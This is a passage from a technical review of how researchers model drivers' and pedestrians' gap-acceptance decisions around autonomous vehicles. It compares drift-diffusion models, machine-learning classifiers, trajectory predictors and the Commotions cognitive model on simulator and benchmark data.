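This gives 63% with the fitted bias and 22% without it. In the model, many of the "go" decisions therefore result from an initial bias that has nothing to do with the approaching AV.

Zgonnikov and colleagues think this bias arose because the navigation system had told drivers to turn left, which made going the default. The way they measured response times may have added to the bias, because pressing a button to report a decision to stay could take longer than pressing the pedal to go, and the model uses the same non-decision time for both. In the confidence experiment, where drivers used buttons for both decisions, "wait" was still about 0.7 seconds slower than "go", so measurement is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

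In 30% of "go" decisions, drivers started pressing the pedal before they could see the AV. These trials had no response time, so the model could not be fitted to them. The bias may well have been strongest in these trials.

### Predicting the withheld nudges

The best version of the model predicted how both nudges affected choices and "go" response times without using any data from them. After a deceleration nudge, drivers took 1.6 seconds on average to decide to stay, which the model overestimated by 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. For the slower AV, it predicted one group of early "stay" decisions and another about two seconds in, once the AV had sped up again, but the data showed only the early group.

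This was a fairly easy test because the nudges were between the long manoeuvres in strength and the same 19 people supplied the data for both fitting and testing. The version without a starting bias also matched the drivers' choices better, although it predicted "go" responses about 0.3 seconds too slow.

In the long deceleration condition, which was part of the fitted data, "go" decisions came in two waves when the AV started with a TTA of 5.5 seconds, and the model reproduced both. Zgonnikov and colleagues write that the early TTA favoured going, but their fitted values give a negative drift then, so the early wave must owe more to the starting bias than to the early TTA. As the AV keeps braking, its TTA climbs to 8.5 seconds, and the drift turns positive about 1.5 seconds after the AV appears, so drivers who are still undecided can then go.

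Zgonnikov and colleagues also simulated nudges that nobody has yet tested on people. For an AV 90 metres away with a TTA of 6 seconds, harder or longer braking made simulated drivers more likely to go, but usually slower to decide. Even when the AV slowed from 15 to 2.5 m/s, 2% of them stayed, because drivers in the model can't reverse a decision to stay. A real driver who sees the AV almost stop would probably reconsider.

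### Adding the driver's own speed

A driver about to overtake is already moving, unlike one waiting to turn left. In the experiment by Sevenster and colleagues, faster drivers accepted more gaps. In 2023, Mohammad and colleagues used data from that experiment to find out where the driver's speed belongs in a drift-diffusion model. They removed decisions with missing or unrealistic response times, leaving 1,758 of 2,097, and sorted the initial speeds into three groups.

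They built eight variants from three choices. The drift could include the driver's initial speed or leave it out. The boundaries could shrink with TTA alone or with everything in the drift. The starting bias could be constant or increase with speed. They then checked which variants reproduced six patterns in the data:

| Pattern | Constant bias (4 variants) | Speed-dependent bias (4 variants) |
|---|---|---|
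| More acceptances at longer distances | 4 | 4 |
| More acceptances at higher speeds | 2 | 4 |
| Rejections slower than acceptances | 4 | 4 |
| Slower responses at longer distances | 2 | 4 |
| Faster acceptances at higher speeds | 0 | 4 |
| Rejection times unaffected by speed | 0 | 3 |

Making the drift depend on speed can explain why faster drivers accept more gaps, but not the response times. In the simplest drift-diffusion model, with constant drift and no starting bias, acceptances and rejections take equally long on average. Changing the drift therefore changes both times, whereas in the data speed affected only how long acceptances took.

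A starting bias can separate them, because moving the starting point towards one boundary moves it away from the other. Mohammad and colleagues let the starting point z depend on the driver's initial speed v₀:

z = 2b / (1 + exp(−0.14(v₀ − 5.8))) − b

In the fitted version of M6, the preferred model variant, the evidence starts 15% of the way from the midpoint to the "overtake" boundary when the driver is travelling at 8 m/s, and 41% of the way at 12 m/s. The faster driver therefore needs 30% less evidence to accept the gap and 22% more to reject it than the slower driver does.

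This alone would make rejections slower at higher speeds, but they were not slower. Rejection times probably stay level in the model because a faster driver also closes the gap sooner, which strengthens the drift towards rejection.

### What the bias contributes in M6

M6 was the simplest of the three variants that reproduced all six patterns. It has nine free parameters (the paper's table says eight, but its text says nine and it lists nine fitted values). Its drift is

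drift = 0.07 × (TTA + 0.11d − 47)

At 160 metres the drift is 0.07 × (TTA − 29.4). At 220 metres it is 0.07 × (TTA − 22.8), which is 0.46 higher for the same TTA.

The paper doesn't list the TTAs, but they can't exceed the time a driver would take to cover the distance if the oncoming vehicle were standing still. At 10 m/s, that is 16 seconds for 160 metres and 22 seconds for 220 metres. The table compares these limits with a TTA of 6 seconds. The probabilities use the formula for P(go) above, with the drift and boundaries held at their initial values.

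| Driver at 10 m/s | 160 m | 220 m |
|---|---|---|
| Drift at a TTA of 6 s | −1.64 | −1.18 |
| Drift at the longest possible TTA | −0.94 | −0.06 |
| Chance of overtaking at that TTA, without bias | 9% | 46% |
| Chance of overtaking at that TTA, with bias | 19% | 61% |

For this driver, the drift is negative at both distances, whatever the oncoming vehicle's speed. The starting bias adds 0.35 to 0.40 units of evidence towards overtaking, about as much as the extra 60 metres add in 0.8 seconds. This bias doubles her chance of overtaking at 160 metres and raises it by 15 percentage points at 220 metres.

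The regression by Sevenster and colleagues gives acceptance rates of 18% and 79% for the same driver. M6 gives 8% and 14% at a TTA of 6 seconds, and comes much closer to the regression's rates at the longest TTAs. The oncoming vehicle in that experiment was accelerating, so it may well have been moving slowly when the driver first saw it.

M6 would fit equally well if drivers were going faster because they were already leaning towards overtaking. Sevenster and colleagues raised this possibility. Mohammad and colleagues also judged the variants only on whether they reproduced the general patterns in all drivers' combined data, and held no data back for testing.

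### An oncoming car that brakes during overtaking

In 2024, Mohammad and colleagues ran an overtaking experiment in which the oncoming vehicle changed speed. Thirty drivers, half of them women, followed a vehicle that slowed from 60 to 45 km/h. When they moved left to look past it, an oncoming car appeared 240 or 280 metres away with a TTA of 6 or 10 seconds. The car either held its speed or braked at 2.5 or 5 m/s² for two seconds and then returned to its original speed over the next two seconds.

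Drivers met what they thought were AVs in one session and HDVs in the other. In the HDV session, the experimenter sat out of sight and pretended to drive the oncoming car with a second steering wheel, which was not connected to anything. The same software controlled the car in both sessions. The supposed HDV had an animated driver, while the AV had an empty seat and a sensor on the roof. Since the cars moved identically, any difference in drivers' behaviour would have to come from what they believed about the car or how it looked.

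Among 3,438 decisions, Mohammad and colleagues found no evidence that vehicle type affected overtaking (p = 0.96). A difference equivalent to about 6 or 7 metres of distance in either direction remains possible, at least for drivers who met the AV first. Some drivers overtook more often in front of one type of vehicle, but they differed in which type. Drivers felt equally safe in both sessions. These results contrast with the shorter cut-in gaps ahead of Waymo cars on real roads.

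The experiment could still have missed an effect of surprise or uncertainty, because drivers knew before each session which type of vehicle they would meet. Mohammad and colleagues suggest mixing the types, but point out that drivers may struggle to recognize an AV from so far away.

Braking had no detectable effect on choices or response times either. Each extra metre of initial distance raised the log odds of overtaking by about 0.048, almost exactly as in the experiment by Sevenster and colleagues. Converted to metres with this figure, the uncertainty about hard braking ranges from an effect equal to starting the car 3 metres closer to one equal to starting it 6 metres further away, compared with a car at constant speed.

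Hard braking leaves the car 2.5 metres further back after one second, 10 metres after two seconds and 20 metres by the end of the manoeuvre. Drivers therefore took account of much less than the full distance they gained. The data can't rule out that they responded to the small change in the first second.

### Why braking might matter at 80 metres but not at 240

Mohammad and colleagues suggest that drivers may be unable to see this kind of braking from 240 metres or more, or that the simulator's 65-inch screen may not have shown it clearly enough. If the screen was the cause, drivers might respond to such braking on a real road. No one has tested either explanation directly.

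By a rough calculation, braking changes the AV's image less when the AV is farther away. The image of a car 1.8 metres wide grows at about 1.8 × closing speed / distance² radians per second. In the left-turn experiment, one second of braking slows this growth by about 0.15 degrees per second for the faster AV. In overtaking, with the AV initially 240 metres away at a TTA of 6 seconds, two seconds of harder braking slow it by only 0.05 degrees per second, about a third as much.

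Timing could also contribute. The left-turn nudge reached its full effect on speed after one second of braking, and the overtaking nudge after two. Some drivers may have decided to overtake before the braking had slowed the vehicle much.

Another possible explanation, based on the fitted models, is that drivers relied on different information in the two tasks. One metre of distance has the same weight as 0.005 seconds of TTA in the left-turn model, but 0.52 seconds in the best model from the 2024 overtaking experiment. Braking changes TTA quickly but distance slowly, so a driver who judges mainly by distance will hardly respond to the braking at first.

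With the fitted values, one second of braking increases the drift by 0.6 to 1.0 in the left-turn model. Two seconds of hard braking increase it by only about 0.3 in the overtaking model, again for 240 metres and 6 seconds. This may be why the overtaking model reproduced the lack of response without any special assumption. The comparison is tentative because every AV in the left-turn experiment started 80 metres away, which makes it hard to separate the effect of distance from that of TTA.

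### Fixed or shrinking boundaries

Both 2024 papers favoured fixed boundaries. In the nudging study, letting the boundaries shrink barely changed the fit. In the overtaking experiment, the shrinking-boundary versions either turned into fixed-boundary models or fitted worse. Mohammad and colleagues also refitted their new model to the 2023 data and found that it did about as well as M6. This is not surprising, because M6's boundaries hardly shrink. At 220 metres and a TTA of 6 seconds, they fall by about a tenth in two seconds.

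A model with shrinking boundaries should always be able to fit at least as well as one with fixed boundaries, because the two are identical when the rate of shrinking is zero. So a worse fit is weak evidence against shrinking boundaries, unless it comes only from the penalty for extra parameters. In the thesis version of the overtaking study, Mohammad and colleagues report that their fitting procedure did not find the best values for the shrinking-boundary model. The refit to the 2023 data therefore supports fixed boundaries better than the overtaking study does.

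Shrinking boundaries had seemed necessary to explain the 2022 left-turn data, because "go" responses were slower when TTA was longer. In the nudging study, "go" responses showed this pattern only with the long deceleration. Zgonnikov and colleagues point out that the 2022 experiment used longer distances, which may have changed the time pressure drivers felt. It also did not measure response times for "stay" decisions, which help to estimate the boundaries.

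Another possibility, suggested by the 2024 overtaking data, is that shrinking boundaries are needed mainly for comfortable gaps, where the evidence favours going throughout the decision. In those data, acceptances did become slower as TTA increased, and a model with fixed boundaries still reproduced this. As the previous section showed, fixed boundaries can produce this pattern when the drift is negative. In the overtaking model, the drift is negative from the start at 240 metres. At 280 metres it begins slightly positive but turns negative within half a second.

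Other research on drivers is inconclusive. Bontje and colleagues review models of emergency braking and steering in which the boundaries could shrink but hardly did. They also describe a study in which drivers approaching a yellow light needed the least evidence when their time to the stop line was intermediate. A boundary that only shrinks as time runs out can't reproduce that pattern.

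## Machine learning, and a test against logistic and cognitive models

The drift-diffusion models in the last two sections have at most ten parameters, and their structure comes from a theory of how people decide. Machine-learning models have hundreds of parameters or more and rely on very little theory. Researchers studying gap acceptance first used them to classify gaps as accepted or rejected.

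### Classifiers

Nagalla, Pothuganti and Pawar (2017), in *Analyzing Gap Acceptance Behavior at Unsignalized Intersections*, used video of drivers crossing a major road with a speed limit of 40 km/h. Each of their 1,234 observations records the approaching vehicle's distance and speed, the types of the two vehicles, and the driver's decision. They trained three classifiers on 80% of the observations. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs. A random forest combines many trees, each trained on a random resample of the data. A support vector machine finds the boundary, which can be curved, that separates accepted from rejected gaps by the widest margin.

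The decision tree is simple enough to print in full:

| Distance of approaching vehicle | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Under 24 m | reject |
| 24–34 m | accept if its speed is below 26 km/h |
| 34–58 m | accept if its speed is below 45 km/h |
| Over 58 m | accept |

Vehicle type dropped out when the algorithm pruned the less useful branches. On the 247 observations held back for testing, the three classifiers scored as follows:

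| | Support vector machine | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions predicted correctly | 94% | 93% | 97% |
| Acceptances caught | 86% | 81% | 90% |
| Rejections recognised | 97% | 95% | 98% |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because most of the decisions were easy. About two-thirds of the gaps were under 24 metres, and drivers rejected 98% of those. The accuracies that Nagalla and colleagues give for each branch of the tree imply that a single threshold at 34 metres would have been right about 91% of the time. Between 24 and 58 metres, where the decision is harder, the full tree was right only about 77% of the time.

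The tree also makes some odd predictions because it cuts the data into rectangles. It predicts that a person will accept the gap when a car is 35 metres away at 44 km/h, which will arrive in 2.9 seconds, but reject it when a car is 33 metres away at 27 km/h, which will take 4.4 seconds. A random forest smooths these abrupt changes by averaging trees that cut the data in different places.

*Machine Learning-Based Gap Acceptance Model for Uncontrolled Intersections Under Mixed Traffic Conditions* (2023) tested logistic regression, which Nagalla and colleagues did not, and found that it performed about as well as a support vector machine and worse than a neural network. In the benchmark described below, logistic regression was hard to beat, so whether other models outperform it seems to depend on the data.

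### A network that runs at every time step

Mertens and colleagues trained a small neural network on every frame of recorded traffic rather than on one snapshot per gap, which lets it follow a gap that changes. The network predicts whether a driver who has to yield will enter first, based on her speed, her distance from the point where she is committed to entering, and the speed and distance of the vehicle with priority. A second network uses this decision, the road layout and any vehicle ahead of her to predict her acceleration. A simulation runs both networks and then moves all the vehicles forward, repeating this every 0.2 seconds for 10 seconds.

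If the vehicle with priority brakes, the next step of the calculation uses its new speed and distance, and the output can switch from "wait" to "go". This justifies a higher rating for dynamic updating than the "indirect" that Mohammad and colleagues gave machine learning. The timing is less realistic because Mertens and colleagues assume no reaction time, so the simulated driver responds as soon as the output switches, much like the drivers in the replayed games.

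The first network predicted 94.5% of the decisions in the validation data correctly, compared with 86.0% for SUMO's rule. In this test, SUMO's rule assumed that every approaching vehicle was travelling at its maximum permitted speed, which probably reduced its accuracy. When run forward, the whole simulation correctly predicted which vehicle went first in 83.6% of conflicting pairs. This is harder because errors in one vehicle's predicted motion affect every later decision. All these figures come from about six minutes of validation data at one junction in Aachen, Germany.

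The recordings also contain little information about how drivers respond when more distant vehicles brake. The camera covered only the last 35 metres of the main road, which a car travels in 2.5 seconds at 50 km/h. The researchers extended each recorded path backwards at constant speed, so vehicles beyond that range never brake in the data. Acceleration is also not an input, so the network cannot distinguish a car braking through 30 km/h from one cruising at 30 km/h.

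### What a predicted path implies

AV developers more often use trajectory predictors, which forecast where a vehicle will be at each moment over the next few seconds. A widely used example is Trajectron++, released in 2020. *Smooth-Trajectron++* (Westerhout, Schumann and Zgonnikov, 2023) describes how it works. One network summarises the vehicle's recent positions and speeds, a second the map, and a third the surrounding road users, weighted by how much each seems to matter. A final network turns the combined summary into a possible future path. Each run can produce a different path, so repeated runs give a range of possibilities.

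Such a model never outputs "accept" or "reject", but the decision can be inferred from its predicted paths. If 70 of 100 paths take the driver across before the AV arrives, the predicted probability that she accepts the gap is 70%. Those 70 paths also give a distribution of the times at which she enters the AV's lane. Mohammad and colleagues gave machine learning a "no" for response time, which is therefore right for classifiers but not for trajectory predictors.

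However, entry time isn't quite the same as response time. A driver who starts 5 metres before the conflict point and accelerates at 2.5 m/s² reaches it 2 seconds after she begins to move. An AV planning its own path mainly needs the entry time. A researcher studying how long decisions take would have to find when the driver begins to accelerate in the predicted path.

### A common benchmark

In *Benchmarking Behavior Prediction Models in Gap Acceptance Scenarios*, Schumann, Kober and Zgonnikov (2022) built software that converts between these kinds of prediction, so researchers can test a classifier and a trajectory predictor on the same data. They define a gap as open once no other vehicle remains between the AV and the place where the two paths meet. The gap closes when the AV enters that place, and the driver accepts it if she enters first.

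A model can make its prediction when the gap opens, when the gap reaches a fixed size, or at the last moment when the AV could still brake safely. Later predictions are easier but leave the AV less time to act on them.

The benchmark includes lane changes on German motorways, entries to German roundabouts (the rounD data set), and the left turns from the 2022 simulator experiment by Zgonnikov and colleagues. The full motorway data contain 7,026 rejected gaps and 1,406 accepted ones, but many of the drivers who "rejected" a gap may never have wanted to change lanes, a problem Farah and Toledo had also faced with overtaking. Schumann and colleagues therefore added a restricted version with 1,001 rejections by drivers who showed some sign of wanting to move over, such as changing lanes later.

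They scored the models in three main ways:

1. The area under the ROC curve, as in the fuzzy-logic comparison, measures how well a model ranks acceptances above rejections.
2. The average displacement error is the mean distance between the predicted and the actual position over the whole path.
3. The true negative rate under perfect recall measures how much needless braking a model could prevent. It lowers the cut-off for "accept" until the model misses no acceptance in the test data, and then counts the share of rejections that the model still recognises.

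The third score matches what an AV needs at the last safe moment, when failing to predict an acceptance could cause a crash. But one unusual driver can determine the result. If a model gives only a 3% chance of acceptance to a driver who did pull out, the cut-off has to fall to 3%. The roundabout data contain only 33 acceptances after the last safe moment, so a random test set has about seven.

### Random and critical splits

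Each model is trained on 80% of the data and tested on the other 20%. A random split assigns decisions to the two sets by chance. The critical split, as a later study calls it, puts the least intuitive decisions in the test set: the smallest gaps that drivers accepted and the largest that they rejected. It tests whether a model trained on ordinary behaviour can predict unusual behaviour.

The critical split is an unusual held-out test because it always penalises models for relying on gap size, which is generally the best predictor. Suppose the accepted gaps in a critical test set are all 4 seconds long and the rejected ones all 6 seconds. A model that ranks longer gaps as more acceptable would get every comparison wrong and score 0, well below guessing. The overlap is rarely this complete, but a model can do well only by using other information, such as whether the driver has already started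 to move.

Schumann and colleagues tested two trajectory predictors and four models that predict only acceptance or rejection: logistic regression, a random forest, a deep neural network, and a combination of all the others. Among these four, logistic regression had the best area under the curve in all 16 random-split cases but in only 2 of the 16 critical-split cases. The best result on lane changes always came from one of these four models, but the trajectory predictors did about as well on roundabouts and left turns. Of the two trajectory predictors, Trajectron++ consistently beat the newer one, which has ten times as many trainable parameters, perhaps because the data sets were too small to train the larger model properly.

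No model did much better than guessing on the critical splits at the last safe moment, the situation in which an AV would most need a reliable prediction.

They wanted to include a drift-diffusion model but couldn't, because fitting one takes many simulations for every distinct situation. The 2022 left-turn experiment had only nine combinations of distance and TTA, whereas almost every gap in natural traffic is different.

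### How the Commotions model decides

The cognitive model that researchers later tested on the benchmark is called Commotions, after the project that produced it. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, developed it by combining theories from several parts of psychology. For a driver who meets an AV, each time step goes as follows:

1. She perceives the AV's position with some error and combines the new reading with her earlier ones, much as in the overtaking model by Stefansson and colleagues.
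2. She considers the two possible outcomes, in which she goes first or the AV does, and estimates how likely the AV is to behave in line with each. She assumes that it probably prefers whatever is better for it.
3. For each adjustment she could make to her own speed, she imagines how both outcomes would unfold. Progress adds to an action's value, while delay, discomfort and breaking priority rules reduce it. She weights the two outcomes by their probabilities.
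4. She adds these values to a running evaluation from earlier steps and changes what she is doing only when another action has become clearly better.

An invented example shows how this produces a delay. Going is worth 4 if the AV lets her in and −3 if it doesn't, because she would have to brake hard. She thinks there is a 60% chance that it will let her in, so going is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Waiting is worth 0.5, so going has an advantage of 0.7. If her running evaluation at each step is the average of its previous value and this advantage, it rises from 0 to 0.35, then 0.53, then 0.61. With a threshold of 0.6, she goes at the third step. If the advantage had been 2, she would have gone at the first step.

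Markkula and colleagues originally modelled a driver and a pedestrian. They began with five known behaviours and added assumptions until the model could produce all of them. A version that accounted for only the next half second produced two of the five. Adding beliefs about the other person's intentions did not make the simulated driver stop unusually early to encourage a pedestrian to cross, or speed up to claim priority. These behaviours appeared once the driver also valued outcomes further into the future.

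The fifth behaviour was hesitation, in which pedestrians slow down before crossing in front of a car that isn't yielding. Random noise in the value of each action, as in a drift-diffusion model, made simulated pedestrians speed up as often as slow down, whereas noise in their perception made them slow down. If a pedestrian is unsure of the car's TTA, the car may arrive sooner or later than she thinks, but arriving sooner would harm her far more than arriving later would help her. Errors in perception therefore lower the value of crossing more often than they raise it.

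### The comparison

Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic*, adapted the Commotions model for prediction and compared it with Trajectron++ and logistic regression. They first made Commotions run about 10,000 times faster. Because it handles only two vehicles on straight, crossing paths, they reduced each real situation to the vehicles' speeds and distances from the conflict point. They then ran the model repeatedly for each situation and recorded how often and when the simulated driver entered first.

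They used the roundabout and left-turn data from the benchmark and added a driving-simulator data set of crossings at right-angled junctions. They evaluated each model on ten random splits and one critical split of each data set.

On the random splits of the roundabout data, the average displacement error was 1.08 metres for Commotions, 1.33 for logistic regression and 1.43 for Trajectron++. Commotions and logistic regression do not produce two-dimensional paths, so the benchmark trains one copy of Trajectron++ on accepted gaps and another on rejected gaps, then draws paths from each in proportion to the predicted chance of acceptance. The 1.08 metres is therefore the error of Commotions combined with Trajectron++.

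Using logistic regression to decide how many paths to draw from each copy lowered the error by 0.10 metres compared with Trajectron++ alone, and using Commotions instead lowered it by another 0.25 metres. Schumann and colleagues suggest that Commotions did better because it also predicts when the driver will enter, so the software can discard paths with the wrong timing. Nobody has checked whether logistic regression combined with a simple regression for entry time would do as well.

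The next table counts the cases in which Commotions was significantly better or worse than each rival. There are three cases for displacement error and eight for accept-or-reject predictions.

| | Random splits | Critical splits |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement error, against Trajectron++ | 3 better, 0 worse | 0 better, 0 worse |
| Displacement error, against logistic regression | 2 better, 0 worse | 2 better, 0 worse |
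| Accept or reject, against Trajectron++ | 1 better, 2 worse | 0 better, 2 worse |
| Accept or reject, against logistic regression | 1 better, 2 worse | 6 better, 0 worse |

The three models performed mostly similarly when predicting accept-or-reject decisions on random splits. The clearest difference was between Commotions and logistic regression on the critical splits. Schumann and colleagues take this as a sign that cognitive theory makes a model more reliable in unusual situations.

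But Trajectron++ uses no cognitive theory, and Commotions never outperformed it on a critical split, so cognitive theory is not necessary for handling these cases. Logistic regression may do badly on them simply because its prediction is based on a weighted sum of the inputs, which makes it hard to discount gap size when other inputs suggest the opposite decision.

Trajectron++ had one advantage: it received two-dimensional positions, which it needs to run. To see how much this mattered, the researchers also gave logistic regression two-dimensional inputs. On the roundabout and left-turn data, this helped in three of eight random-split cases. On the critical splits, it helped in one case and hurt in another. The extra information may explain why Trajectron++ sometimes performed best on random splits, but there is little sign that it explains the results on critical splits.

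The restrictions worked against Trajectron++ in other respects. It received only two time steps of movement, just enough to calculate a speed, and no information about other vehicles. In the 2022 benchmark, models generally predicted better with ten time steps than with two. The comparison shows how well each model predicts with the little information Commotions can use, but an AV would normally have much more.

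The researchers also chose versions of Commotions in a way that favoured it. They tried 16 and picked the best one for displacement error and another for the remaining scores. They used the same test sets to choose these versions and to compare them with the other models, so some of Commotions' advantage may be luck.

The study also doesn't show which part of Commotions is responsible for its performance. The 16 versions differed in how the fitting worked, whether drivers controlled their acceleration or the rate at which it changed, and whether the model also simulated the AV's decisions. All of them included evidence accumulation, so we don't know whether a version without it would have predicted just as well.

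Both chosen versions assume that the AV keeps its speed. Also simulating the AV's decisions made little difference on random splits, and on critical splits it made predictions worse more often than better. This is surprising for a model designed to explain interaction, but in these data the other vehicle had priority and may seldom have needed to react. The result doesn't show how well Commotions would predict a driver's response to an AV that brakes for her.

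Adding a little cognitive theory to a neural network has had mixed results too. Westerhout and colleagues modified Trajectron++ so that the weight it gives each type of road user changes only gradually, because people can't shift their attention quickly. The modification reduced displacement errors on city driving data from Boston and Singapore, but brought no consistent improvement on the benchmark's lane changes with either kind of split.

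### Does a low error mean human-like behaviour?

A model can have a low displacement error and still predict a path that no driver would take. Suppose that in some situation half the drivers move 3.6 metres sideways into the next lane and half stay in their own. A model that always predicts one of these two paths is right half the time and wrong by 3.6 metres the other half, which gives a root mean square error (RMSE) of 2.5 metres. A model that always predicts a path along the line between the lanes is wrong by 1.8 metres every time, so its RMSE is only 1.8 metres.

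Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond RMSE*, looked for such problems in three trajectory predictors trained on recordings from two US highways. The first is a neural network. The second generates candidate paths from a map and revises them if vehicles would collide. The third estimates where each driver is heading and ignores all other vehicles. Their errors when predicting five seconds ahead were 4.5, 5.6 and 6.2 metres. The researchers also analysed the predicted paths as if they were recordings of human drivers.

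In merging, the vehicle that would reach the merge point clearly earlier at its current speed almost always goes first. All three predictors reproduced this pattern almost perfectly (R² above 0.99), including the one that ignores other vehicles, so predicting who goes first in ordinary traffic apparently doesn't require a model of interaction. An AV that relied on the predictor that ignores other vehicles would usually be right, but it couldn't use it to find out whether braking would encourage someone to merge, because the prediction would be the same whether or not the AV braked.

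The predictors did worse on courtesy lane changes, in which a highway driver moves over to make room for a merging vehicle. On one of the highways, people changed lanes more often when they and a merging driver were due to arrive within a second of each other. None of the predictors reproduced this increase. The neural network had the lowest error but predicted the fewest lane changes near the merge.

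The evidence for this human pattern is rather weak. The difference was significant (p = 0.037) in only one of ten comparisons, which covered two highways and five time windows. If there were no real effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 40%. Srinivasan and colleagues also analysed only the most likely path from each predictor. A model that correctly gives a lane change a 30% chance in every case would never have one in its most likely path.

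All three predictors also brought vehicles within 0.3 metres of each other more often than human drivers did. Some of these near-collisions probably occurred because the method placed one predicted vehicle among others that followed their recorded paths and couldn't make room for it, but a human driver would still have stayed farther from those vehicles.

Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't ask how low a model's error needs to be, because we can't tell from the error which behaviours the model gets right. For gap acceptance, this means checking separately whether a model correctly predicts the decision to accept or reject a gap, as the benchmark does.

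*STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) extended the benchmark to general driving data and tested four recent prediction models. The table gives results for models trained and tested on the roundabout data. The displacement error is for the best of six predicted paths, so it isn't comparable with the figures for Commotions.

| | Displacement error | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
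| Wayformer | 1.36 m | 0.974 |
| AutoBot | 1.65 m | 0.986 |
| ADAPT | 1.74 m | 0.990 |
| FJMP | 2.02 m | 0.990 |

The four models rank in almost exactly the opposite order on displacement error and on predicting who enters the roundabout first. Wayformer has the lowest displacement error but is the worst at predicting who enters first, while FJMP has the highest error and ties for the best predictions. Schumann and colleagues suggest that FJMP benefits from predicting all vehicles together, while Wayformer predicts each one separately. ADAPT and AutoBot also predict vehicles together, which fits this explanation, but four models are too few to establish it. The differences in area under the curve are also small, and some models' scores on the larger driving data set varied considerably between splits.

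A change of location also affected the two scores differently. When the researchers trained the same models only on a large data set collected mostly in the United States and tested them on the German roundabouts, displacement errors rose to between 3.1 and 5.8 metres, but the area under the curve stayed between 0.966 and 0.984. The models could still rank drivers by how likely they were to enter first, but predicted the drivers' paths much less accurately.

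A model can rank drivers correctly and still give probabilities too inaccurate to use. For example, a model that gives every driver who enters first a 20% chance of doing so and every other driver a 10% chance ranks them perfectly, even though the drivers given 20% always enter first. The average difference between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was 26 percentage points for FJMP trained on the roundabouts and 42 to 50 points for the other three. Wayformer's figure was exactly 50 points whichever data it was trained on, so part of the problem may lie in how the software calculates the probabilities. Until someone checks this, an AV could use these models to judge which of two drivers is more likely to pull out, but not how likely either is to do so.

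## Pedestrians and yielding vehicles: three model types compared

Unlike an overtaking driver, a pedestrian at the kerb can wait to see whether the car stops. When a car yields, some pedestrians cross as soon as the gap opens and others wait until the car has almost stopped, but few cross in between. Crossing times therefore have two peaks, and a model with one critical gap and one typical response time can't reproduce both.

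The pause in the middle follows largely from how TTA changes while a car brakes. In one condition of the experiment used by Tian, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Interacting with Yielding Vehicles*, a car approaches at 25 mph (11.2 m/s), starts braking 38.5 metres from the pedestrian and stops 2.5 metres short of her. With steady braking, these are the values along the way:

| Time since braking began | Distance | TTA | Looming | Tau-dot |
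|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 38.5 m | 3.4 s | 0.8°/s | −0.47 |
| 2.0 s | 20 m | 2.6 s | 2.2°/s | −0.43 |
| 3.5 s | 10 m | 2.0 s | 5.6°/s | −0.33 |
| 4.7 s | 5 m | 1.7 s | 12.7°/s | 0 |
| 5.7 s | 3 m | 2.3 s | 14.8°/s | 2.0 |

The TTA falls by half and does not start to rise until the car is 5 metres away. A pedestrian who thought 3.4 seconds was too short has no reason to accept 2 seconds, unless she notices that the car is braking.

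Looming is the rate at which the car's image expands in her eye. For a car of width w at speed v and distance Z, it is

looming = wv / (Z² + w²/4)

*Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic* (Tian, Markkula and colleagues, 2023) treats looming as the main cue to collision risk. A car at 60 km/h looms twice as fast as one at 30 km/h at the same distance, but half as fast at the same TTA, because it is then twice as far away. This could explain why pedestrians, like the left-turning drivers in the 2022 experiment, accept shorter TTAs from faster cars. Looming is a poor cue to braking, though. In the example, it keeps rising until about a second before the car stops.

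Tau-dot is the rate at which TTA changes:

tau-dot = distance × deceleration / speed² − 1

Tau-dot is the rate at which a car's time to arrival (TTA) changes. It is −1 for a car at constant speed, because TTA falls by one second every second. If the car is braking hard enough to stop before it reaches the pedestrian, tau-dot is at least −0.5.

### Three models on the same data

In a room-sized simulator in Leeds, 60 people aged 19 to 36 walked across a one-lane road between two cars. The second car followed 2, 3, 4 or 5 seconds behind the first, at 25, 30 or 35 mph. It always started braking 38.5 metres away and stopped 2.5 metres away. Each person experienced each of the 12 combinations of gap and speed three times, for a total of 2,160 trials.

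The threshold model that Tian and colleagues propose assumes that pedestrians switch from one cue to the other. When the first car has passed, the pedestrian makes a single quick decision based on looming, in radians per second:

P(crosses at once) = 1 / (1 + exp(10.34 + 2.25 × ln(looming)))

The model uses logistic regression with one input for the pedestrian's initial decision. For a 4-second gap, it predicts a 46% chance of crossing at 25 mph and 64% at 35 mph. A pedestrian who waits doesn't reconsider until tau-dot passes a threshold that marks the car as yielding. She then decides again at every step, and her chance of crossing grows with tau-dot. Anyone still waiting crosses once the car has stopped.

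The model draws the delay before the pedestrian sets off from a skewed distribution, with one version for early crossers and another for late ones. A drift-diffusion process with constant drift and a single boundary would produce a distribution with the same formula, so the model includes evidence accumulation in a simplified form. But the distribution for early crossers is the same for every gap, so the model can't make them set off sooner or later when the gap changes.

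The second model is a drift-diffusion model of pedestrians from earlier work, described below. The third is a small neural network with 3,169 parameters. Every tenth of a second, it takes in the car's speed, acceleration and distance and returns the probability that the pedestrian crosses.

Tian and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test to compare the models. The KS distance is the largest difference, at any moment, between the share of people who have started crossing and the share of simulated pedestrians who have. A model "matches" a condition if this distance is small enough that it could be due to chance.

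| | Threshold | Drift-diffusion | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions matched, out of 12 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Average KS distance | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Typical error in mean crossing time | 0.29 or 0.35 s | 0.49 s | 0.69 s |

All three models produced two peaks, but the drift-diffusion model and the network predicted too many pedestrians crossing while the car was still braking. Overall, the drift-diffusion model did about as well as the network, with a larger KS distance but better mean times. With 2-second gaps, it was as close to the data as the threshold model, at 0.17 on average. With gaps of 4 and 5 seconds, it was further from the data, at 0.34 against 0.11 for the threshold model. The paper gives two different figures for the threshold model's error.

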